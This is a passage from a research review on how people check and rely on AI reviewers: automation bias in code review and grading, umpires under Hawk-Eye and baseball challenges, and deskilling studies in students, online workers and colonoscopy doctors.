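Code review is closer to the work that AI reviewers now do, but the main experiment is harder to interpret than the ones on pictures. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews of the programs from 29 developers. For a third of the reviews, the developers started without an existing review. For another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or add to. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, written by the researchers but presented as the work of an AI.

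GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from those reviews submitted reviews that listed a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked unaided. They added hardly any planted problems to the AI's list. GPT-4 missed, for example, a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal instead of base 16.

Reviews written with GPT-4's help reported 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 in unaided reviews, but the extra issues were mostly minor. The developers kept 89% of what GPT-4 had suggested and contributed fewer than five issues of their own. They saved no time, averaging 56 minutes per review with GPT-4's help and 42 without, though the experiment was too small to confirm that difference. They were about equally confident in both kinds of review.

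Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI's review biased the developers, who concentrated on the places it commented on. If the developers had found half of the problems GPT-4 missed, as they would have in a fresh program, the total found would have been about 71%. But that calculation assumes the problems GPT-4 missed were no harder to find than the rest. If GPT-4 found only problems that developers find anyway, even a developer who searched as carefully as ever would have finished with 50% of the problems, so the count alone doesn't prove bias.

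The lines the developers commented on are better evidence of bias, though this evidence also has a weakness. Unaided reviews together covered 484 different lines of code, while reviews that began with GPT-4's comments covered 371, even though a typical review in each group commented on a similar number of lines. The aided developers' comments therefore overlapped more. Some of this overlap was inevitable, because all the aided developers who reviewed a given program started from the same comments and kept most of them.

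Earlier comments can also help reviewers. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 programmers reviewed code with or without seeing another reviewer's comments. The comments helped people find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked, which suggests that a comment can draw attention to a kind of mistake as well as to a particular line.

GPT-4 is far behind the models that review code today, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer one. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still based its warning against over-trust on a controlled experiment with these same results. A better reviewer would leave developers fewer errors to find, and nobody has measured how many of those they would catch. The reviews that started from a list of every planted problem can't show this, because no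 planted problems were left to find. Those reviews still took 57 minutes on average, so developers didn't simply accept the list. The circuit-board results may be a better guide to how people check a reviewer that is nearly always right.

In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They mostly preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

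### Why people let a visible error stand

A hairline crack is easy to overlook, but in other experiments people accepted a machine's wrong answers even when they could see the answer and everything needed to check it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

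The workers caught 82% of the errors in which the figure was garbled, for instance by a wrong digit, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. One figure was correct, but judging it took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers got it right. Trying harder probably wouldn't have prevented many of their mistakes. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, although at £0.75 it may have been too small to matter.

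Workers did reject fewer figures when rejecting took more work. Half of them had to type in the right value for each figure they rejected. This group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. The extra step seems to have made them less willing to object, whether or not a figure was wrong.

Workers' attitudes to AI made the most difference. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it less favourably caught more errors and were more accurate overall, despite rejecting more correct figures. It made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the copper-component study, in which people seemed to adjust to a colleague's actual mistakes, but three examples may be too few to change anyone's mind.

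Time on the task was again a poor indicator of accuracy. Workers spent 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. After adjusting for age, attitudes and other characteristics, however, Beck and colleagues found that slower workers were more accurate.

Because every worker saw an AI's figure, the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without one. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) includes people who worked unaided. The task, classifying patterns of dark and light cells, was easy enough that people made almost no errors on most patterns. The AI's advice was consistently wrong about one type of pattern, and people who received the advice made more errors on that type than people who didn't.

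Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would defer more readily to an AI than to a colleague. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10 that came either from a colleague or from an AI. The grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four answers right and deserved an 8, and in the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved a 2. The teacher then gave their own grade.

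A teacher who let the 5 stand would be three points off. In the harsh version, teachers ended up 1.38 points off on average when the grade came from a colleague and 1.58 points off, about 14% more, when it came from an AI. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics raises the estimated difference to 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. In the lenient version, the source of the grade made no clear difference, and teachers were 1.8 to 1.9 points off either way.

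So the teachers corrected a good part of the error whoever had made it, and the AI label weakened the correction only when the grade was too low. The list told them which answers were right, so a lack of evidence can't explain the error they left uncorrected. It isn't clear how much the wrong grade itself influenced them, because no teacher graded the exercise without seeing a wrong grade. Some may have given a weak student more than 2 points out of kindness.

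Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers hesitated to overrule a harsh AI because it seemed competent and accountable. They call the evidence suggestive because teachers rated the AI only after they had finished grading. The explanation also fits poorly with another of their results: teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou said in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026).

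This can be consistent with Beck and colleagues' finding that more sceptical online workers caught more errors. They compared individuals, whereas the teachers were sceptical as a group and deferred to the AI on average. The most sceptical teachers may still have deferred least. The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were confident with technology, those under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees. That fits the result for the online workers, but the differences between groups of teachers were too uncertain to be strong evidence.

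Telling people to expect errors may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), 93% of people who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, compared with 82% of those who hadn't. But people who notice some mistakes can still miss others. People who accepted more of the bad advice also rated the AI as more helpful.

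People don't necessarily check something less carefully because they know a machine wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to follow developers as they reviewed Python code with planted faults. Some passages were labelled as written by an AI tool, which was fictional. As the title indicates, the label didn't reduce the developers' scrutiny, and they took more time. But the label identified only who had written the code, so it gave the developers no reason to think that someone had already done part of their checking.

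Some experts make the opposite mistake and give a machine's findings too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found that their performance didn't improve on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own information, even though they and the AI were often right or wrong for the same reasons.

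## Do people take less care when a reviewer will come after them?

It isn't clear whether people take less care when they know a reviewer will check their work. The evidence is thinner and more mixed than it is for people who check second. In the laboratory double checks, inspectors who went first searched as hard as people working alone. The best evidence from real work comes from tennis and baseball umpires, who make their calls knowing that a machine may overrule them. Nobody seems to have run the most useful experiment for AI review, which would ask people to write, code or calculate, tell half of them that an AI will correct the result, and score both groups' work before any correction.

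Most workplaces can't make that comparison from their own records, because they keep only the corrected version. The errors left in an edited article don't show how careful the writer was. In sport, cameras can show where the ball went, and researchers can work out what the umpire called before anyone objected.

### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

In March 2006, men's professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls. The umpires still call first, without help. A player who disagrees can then ask for a ruling from Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. The ruling appears on a large screen in the stadium, so the crowd sees when it overrules the umpires. Players have two or three challenges per set and lose one only when they are wrong. They very rarely run out, so the umpires can almost always be challenged.

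Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared umpires' first calls in 109 men's singles matches without this review and 589 with it. They could make this comparison because Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. They inferred most calls from what happened next. For instance, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, the umpires must have called it in.

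The umpires didn't become less accurate overall. On balls that landed within 100 mm of a line, their initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, after adjustment for the type of shot and match. The standard error was 0.8 points, so the true change could be zero or a modest improvement, but a rise in the error rate of more than about half a point is unlikely. The error rate fell by 2.3 points on shots after the serve and didn't change on serves. These results are from the November 2026 version of the paper, which is more cautious than a 2024 version. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier version as showing that review reduced overall errors on close calls.

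With review, the kind of mistake umpires made changed more than the number of mistakes. Without review, they wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 percentage points lower with review. That decrease could be chance on its own, but the difference between the changes on the two sides of the line is statistically significant.

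The rules of tennis give umpires a reason to prefer wrongly calling a ball in to wrongly calling it out. If they wrongly call a ball in during a rally, Hawk-Eye's ruling settles who won the point. If they wrongly call it out, the call stops the rally. Even after Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was in, the chair umpire must judge whether the other player could have returned it, and then award the point or order a replay. The players may dispute that decision too. Almog and colleagues think the umpires began calling more doubtful balls in to avoid such arguments.

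Calling doubtful balls in may also be a sensible way to use the reviewer, because review can correct a wrong "in" call more cleanly than a wrong "out" call. Challenges also overturned 34% of wrong "in" calls, compared with 22% of wrong "out" calls. The table gives unadjusted figures per 100 calls on balls that landed within 100 mm of a line.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "in" calls | 5.6 | 6.2 |
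| Wrong "out" calls | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All wrong calls at first | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Corrected after a challenge | – | 3.5 |
| Still wrong afterwards | 13.9 | 9.0 |

If the umpires had kept calling as before and challenges had corrected the same share of each mistake, 10.2 calls would still have been wrong. The umpires' own response therefore accounts for about a quarter of the improvement, assuming a wrong "in" call and a wrong "out" call do equal harm. If a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm, the umpires' response would have made the review system less valuable.

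One result does look like people taking less care. On serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. Balls that close to the line are the hardest to judge on any shot. The increase may come from the general tendency to call balls "in" rather than from inattention, and the data can't separate the two.

Being overruled in public may have kept the umpires careful. After Hawk-Eye overruled them, their later close calls in the same match shifted away from that kind of mistake, and the shift was larger if they had wrongly stopped play. Differences between tournaments can't explain a shift within a single match. But players choose which calls to challenge, so the evidence is only suggestive.

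Tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and nearly all the matches without review came earlier than the matches with it. Among tournaments that appear in the data both with and without review, the shift from one kind of error to the other is about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. The records also don't identify individual umpires, so some may have taken less care while others took more. Umpires were already under scrutiny before review was introduced, because television commentators could use Hawk-Eye replays to expose their errors.

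Challenges also corrected only about 28% of the wrong calls in the table. In the model of an author who expects a reviewer, a catch rate that low raises the risk of error below which the author should stop checking by a factor of about 1.4, compared with a factor of five for a reviewer that catches 80%. An umpire also has to watch every ball, while a programmer can skip testing. Tennis umpires therefore had less to gain by relaxing than an author whose reviewer reads every line.

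### Baseball's first season of challenges

Major League Baseball adopted a similar arrangement in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the home-plate umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone (a strike) or missed it (a ball). The batter, pitcher or catcher can then challenge the call, and an automated system gives the final ruling on a public display. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. In 1,974 games up to 24 August, players challenged 8,447 calls, and the system overturned 53.6% of them.

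Lee and colleagues compared the umpires' original calls in 2026 with those from the previous eleven seasons. They separated where umpires drew the edge of the strike zone from how consistently they drew it. In the basic form of their model, a pitch that lands d inches inside the edge of a fixed reference zone has this chance of being called a strike:

1/(1 + exp(−(d + α)/σ))

α is how many inches the umpires' edge lies outside the reference edge, and σ measures how gradually the chance of a strike call falls across the umpires' edge. That chance is 73% for a pitch σ inches inside their edge and 27% for one σ inches outside it. An umpire who paid less attention would probably call similar pitches less consistently, which would raise σ.

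In 2026, σ stayed close to its earlier trend, so the challenge system brought no visible loss of consistency and no clear gain. But α fell below its trend, meaning that umpires called a smaller zone. As in tennis, the balance of errors changed. Umpires called strikes on 25.0% of four-seam fastballs (the most common pitch) that passed just outside the reference zone, down from 41.9%. Their error rate on four-seam fastballs just inside the zone barely moved, from 15.3% to 15.4%, but on changeups, a slower pitch, the error rate just inside the zone rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

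Fewer errors don't show that umpires took more care, because the league redefined the strike zone in the same season. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the 2026 zone, which umpires in earlier years weren't trying to call. The model for α and σ adjusts for the new definition, but the error rates don't. All the umpires also switched to the new system at once, which left no group on the old one for comparison.

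After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire widened that edge of the strike zone for the rest of the game. After the opposite correction, the umpire seemed to narrow it, though this result was less certain. Neither adjustment was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game. Almog and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Michopoulos and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught*, in which uneven pressure from challenges shifted umpires' thresholds within games.

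This reviewer also missed many errors, because it could rule only on calls that players challenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged it about 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side about 31% to 65%. Part of one season is too short to show whether umpires will lose skill, rather than just take less care.

### Writing captions for an AI judge

The most relevant experiment on written work found that people wrote differently for an AI than for a human. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. They told 105 workers that ChatGPT would judge the captions and 103 that a graduate student would. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Workers competed only with others who had the same kind of judge, so expecting a lenient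 judge gave nobody a reason to relax.

Workers who expected an AI reviewer wrote longer captions in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, compared with 229 characters in 94 seconds for those who expected a person. Among captions of equal length, those written for the AI were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on the measure of quality. The difference appeared whether PhD students or an AI graded the captions.

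The workers judged by AI were also almost twice as likely to paste in text, which the researchers took as a sign of using an outside tool such as a chatbot. Captions written with outside help tended to be better, so pasting doesn't explain the lower quality. The workers may have guessed that an AI would reward length, or may have cared less about impressing it.

The AI in this experiment graded the captions but didn't correct them, so workers couldn't rely on it to fix a weak caption, which could cost them the bonus. The results suggest that an AI reader puts less pressure on people than a human one does, but they don't show whether people take less care when they expect an AI to fix their mistakes. Every group was graded, so the AI may still have made workers more careful than they would have been with no grader. The experiment also took place in November 2024, and people who have since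 used much stronger models may have different expectations of what an AI will notice.

### Spelling and typing

People know that spelling software corrects their errors. Government Technology reported an experiment in which students looked for errors on the same page with or without spelling and grammar software. Students with high verbal scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it. Those with lower scores averaged 12.3 and 17. The high scorers lost most of their advantage, which is consistent with the arithmetic of adding a reviewer, since careful authors can slip the least before the reviewer's benefit is lost.

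But the software marks suspected errors while the person works. The experiment therefore can't show whether the students searched less because they expected help, or whether they let the marks guide them, as the second inspectors in the double-check experiments could have.

Typing on a phone gives the opposite result. *The Limits of Expert Text Entry Speed* describes user studies in which people remained averse to typing errors despite autocorrect, although they could have typed faster and let the software fix the slips. It also models how this aversion affects expert typing. But typists see each slip at once and have to watch whether the software repairs it properly, while a programmer who leaves a bug in a billing program gets no such reminder.

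### Yahoo without its testers

A company can run a cruder test of whether reviewers make people less careful by removing the reviewers. Yahoo did this in 2014 and 2015, when it stopped letting engineers hand finished code to a separate team for checking. Code then went live without that check, and faulty code could shut down systems that customers were using. *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net* (Perry, 2015) reports that Yahoo said it had fewer errors and developed software much faster after the change.

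Yahoo's executives wanted engineers to build tools for checking their own code and to think about their jobs differently. They also said, as Perry quotes them in *No More QA*, that people checking at every stage "add so much human error into the chain". This argument is separate from the worry that authors take less care when they expect a reviewer, since a badly done check can do harm even if authors work as carefully as ever.

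In a follow-up interview, *Coding Without a Net at Yahoo, Part Two* (2016), Yahoo's chief architect, Amotz Maimon, declined to release the underlying figures but said that the company was releasing four to five times as many updates and that the relative number of failures caused by changes had fallen by about 80%. If "relative" means per update, the total number of failures was still about 80% to 100% of what it had been, because there were so many more updates. Each update was also smaller and simpler, so it would have been less likely to fail even if the engineers were no more careful.

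Yahoo had also replaced much of the checking it removed. The former testing team had built automated tests, and some of its members became developers. A programmer from Yahoo's advertising group, commenting on Perry's first report, recalled that manual testing had been very slow and that quality control improved once the tests ran automatically. Because automated tests still checked the engineers' work, nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from the engineers taking more care.

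The count of errors may be unreliable as well. Perry's report doesn't define an error, and commenters pointed out that testers report many of the problems a company knows about. Removing the testers could reduce the number of known errors even if the real number stayed the same or grew. One developer who commented on Perry's summary reported the opposite of the effect Yahoo feared. This developer worked harder to find bugs because the testers would always try even harder.

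The online fashion retailer The Iconic made a similar change for a similar reason. According to Slashdot's *Should Developers Do All Their Own QA?*, the retailer's head of development, Oliver Brennan, said that a second layer of testing "just makes people lazy". The company required every new feature to have a switch so that developers could turn the feature off if it was faulty, without releasing new code. His remark shows that managers take the worry seriously, but he was explaining a decision, and the account includes no error figures from before and after it.

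Programmers seem to be leaving some decisions until review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% agreed that authors now discuss a change's design less before submitting it than they did before AI-assisted coding, and 15% disagreed. A design flaw that a short conversation would once have exposed may now reach the reviewer as finished code. But the speed of the new tools may explain the decline in discussion better than reliance on review does.

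### What seems to keep authors careful

These cases differ in who sees a correction, what consequences it has for the author, and how much the author trusts the reviewer. No experiment has varied all three, but each seems to matter.

People may take more care with their first answer if they know someone will see how much they rely on an AI. In the experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers gave an answer about each image, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Those who knew that a human-resources specialist would see their reliance on the AI spent about two seconds (10%) longer on their first answer, though the evidence for this increase was weak. They also followed the AI less often, and their final answers were 2.7 points less accurate. Letting others see when people accept an AI's corrections can therefore discourage them from accepting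 good ones.

People may take more care when a machine monitors their decisions, even if it can't change them. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bradbury, who found some evidence that baseball umpires shirked less under QuesTec, an earlier system that monitored their calls but couldn't overturn them.

The prospect of being corrected can influence people even without a formal penalty. Tennis officials didn't use Hawk-Eye's measurements to assess umpires for the first couple of years, so embarrassment and arguments on court may have been enough to influence their calls. Programmers may mind corrections less when an AI reviews their code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 31% agreed and 12% disagreed that code authors now take review feedback less personally. Interviewees suggested that people feel less ownership of code an AI wrote, and that criticism from an AI doesn't feel like criticism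 from a colleague. Code authors may find such comments easier to accept, but they also have less reason to take care to avoid them.

Trust in the reviewer could make authors more or less careful. An author who thinks the reviewer catches nearly everything has less reason to check, but will also find its corrections harder to dismiss. Hawk-Eye is almost perfect at its task. In the tennis study, Almog and colleagues warn that people may respond differently to a less reliable system, because they can contest its judgment or blame it for overturning their decision. A programmer who has seen an AI reviewer raise false alarms may dismiss its comments but still rely on it to catch serious mistakes.

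## Does the ability to find one's own errors fade?

It may fade, but nobody has clearly shown that it does. In several experiments, people who had just lost an AI's help did worse than people who never had it. Most of these people were learning something new or had used the AI for only a few minutes, so they can hardly have lost an established skill. Among experienced professionals, doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths less often when working without AI after they had started using it than before, but two other studies found no such decline. Most of this research measures how well people do a task or search for something in a patient, and very little of it measures how well they check their own work.

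### What a withdrawal test can show

In a withdrawal test, researchers give people help, take it away, and measure how they perform without it. A good test also includes people who never had the help and measures both groups before the help begins.

Suppose forty programmers can each find 60% of the seeded errors in a piece of code. Twenty work with an AI reviewer for six months and twenty work without one. Then everyone checks new code alone. If the first group now finds 50% and the second still finds 60%, working with the reviewer has probably made people worse at checking or less willing to do it.

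Both comparisons are needed to show that the first group's ability faded. With the reviewer's help, that group might have caught 85% of the errors, then 60% when the help ended. Since they started at 60%, the drop would show only that the reviewer had been useful. Alternatively, the second group might have improved to 70% through practice while the first stayed at 60%. The first group would then have missed a chance to learn because of the reviewer, but they wouldn't have lost any ability.

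Even if people do get worse, the test can't separate lost skill from lost effort. Programmers who are used to having their errors pointed out may be as able as ever but less patient. Researchers can look for signs of effort, such as the time people spend or the problems they abandon. The students in the circuit-board experiment, though, put in the time and still overlooked faults. Researchers can also pay people for each error they find, or test them again some weeks later, since effort should recover faster than skill. Hardly any studies have taken these steps.

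### Students whose comments an AI checked

The experiment closest to an author with an AI reviewer took place in university courses where students comment on one another's work. Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*, followed 1,625 students in 10 courses. For four weeks, software checked the students' comments. If a comment was too general, or too similar to ones the student had written before, the software prompted the student to improve it. For the next four weeks, the researchers divided the students at random into four groups:

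- one kept the AI prompts
- one got no prompts
- one got a checklist for monitoring their own comments instead of the prompts
- one got both the prompts and the checklist

Students who lost the prompts wrote worse comments than those who kept them. The checklist partly made up for losing the prompts. Students who had both did no better than those with the prompts alone.

If the students had learned in the first four weeks what a useful comment contains, they should have kept writing useful comments without being asked. The researchers concluded that students tended to rely on the AI instead of learning from it. A University of Virginia page for teachers, *Impact of AI Assistance on Student Agency*, quotes them as saying the reliance "became apparent when the assistance was removed".

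But every student started with the prompts, so the experiment had no comparison group that had never had help. It shows that the students hadn't absorbed the lesson in four weeks, but not that they ended up worse at commenting than they would have been without the AI. Some of them probably knew how to write a detailed comment and stopped bothering once the prompts were gone. The checklist result suggests this, because reminders can restore a forgotten step but can't quickly restore a lost skill.

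Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, also object that the study didn't directly measure agency, meaning students' control over their own learning, even though its title is about agency. The study's researchers inferred agency from changes in the quality of the comments, which could also have changed because students were tired or short of time late in the course.

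### Giving up when the help ends

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that included people who never had AI help. Online workers in the United States did a series of fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that was already loaded with the answers. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, so the researchers could measure giving up separately from wrong answers.

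| Last three problems | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after losing the AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had the AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after losing the AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had the AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect because more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a short test taken before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in how often people skipped problems was small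 enough to be due to chance.

Giving up explains a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If the people who had lost the AI had skipped problems no more often than the others, and had solved the additional problems they attempted at the others' usual rate, the gap would have narrowed by 40% to 50% in each experiment. This estimate is generous because people tend to skip the problems they find hardest. The rest of the gap comes from wrong answers, which could reflect carelessness or less practice.

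Practice must account for some of the difference between the groups. One group worked through the problems by hand while the other read answers off a sidebar, and Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people get better at them with practice. In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the last three problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more determined.

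Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working unaided no longer seems worth the effort. The workers also had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Loss of skill is an unlikely explanation, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The researchers tested the workers immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. An author whose AI reviewer goes offline for an afternoon might react the same way, then check normally the next morning.

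### Doctors who work without AI again

Colonoscopy gives a better test of an established skill. A doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI tools now analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor searches.

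*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before and after they introduced AI. The AI was on some days and off others, and the main comparison used only examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

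Other changes at the clinics are more plausible explanations. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. They were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why the doctor had ordered the examination for 37% of the patients.

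The results of examinations done with AI give some reason to suspect that the later patients differed from the earlier ones. In the three months after AI arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it arrived. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Either the doctors had become so much worse that AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing examinations done with it to unassisted examinations by doctors whom AI had already made less vigilant.

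The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but by only 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, a drop that could easily be chance. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly luck. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per hundred examinations in both periods, so if they did miss more growths, the additional ones were probably less dangerous.

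In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling in its literature search. It lists seasonal variation among the possible explanations for the drop.

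Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which is a change in effort more than ability. They had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't test this. They also cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while an AI helped them look for growths. Doctors who pick up that habit might keep it when the AI is off.

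In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a third interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, such as making sure the camera sees the whole lining of the bowel. This is the same division of labour, and it works well until the AI is off and nobody does its part. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

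### Two studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), came closer to a full withdrawal test. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

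| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors, polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors, polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got detectably worse. After the AI was gone, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their odds at the start (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). For the inexperienced doctors, the ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). Both ratios account for which doctor did each examination, but not for differences between patients. The Polish estimate was 0.69, below both intervals, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible.

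Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might regain any lost vigilance once they stop using AI permanently, which would again suggest that they had lost a habit of attention rather than a skill.

Other explanations could also reconcile the two studies. If the Polish doctors were missing mainly small polyps, the Norwegian trial could easily have overlooked the same loss because it counted only polyps of 5 mm or more. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced ones were still learning, and their examinations in the last phase came an average of 17 months after those in the first, so the extra experience could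 have hidden some harm from the AI. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase, and the trial had no group of doctors who never used AI.

The timing explanation doesn't fit well with the results of *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which followed colonoscopies at a single centre for three years. The centre put AI in half of its examination rooms, so examinations with and without AI took place over the same period, much as in Poland. The researchers matched similar patients and compared 4,712 examinations. Detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the centre introduced AI seem to have improved. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a modest loss of skill.

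Together, the three studies give little reason to think that a few months with an AI assistant ruins an expert's ability to spot problems. None of them followed doctors who trained with AI from the beginning, the counterparts of Bainbridge's later generations of operators.

### Learners who never acquire the skill

Beginners risk never learning to find errors at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the entire solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

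The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the summary's 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill that matters most for self-checking, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, but their explanation is plausible. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which gave them practice at debugging. When an AI prevents or fixes an error, the person loses a chance to learn from it.

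None of these people had known the library before, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. An experienced author who moves to an unfamiliar subject may therefore be as exposed as a beginner. The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up within a few weeks of ordinary work.

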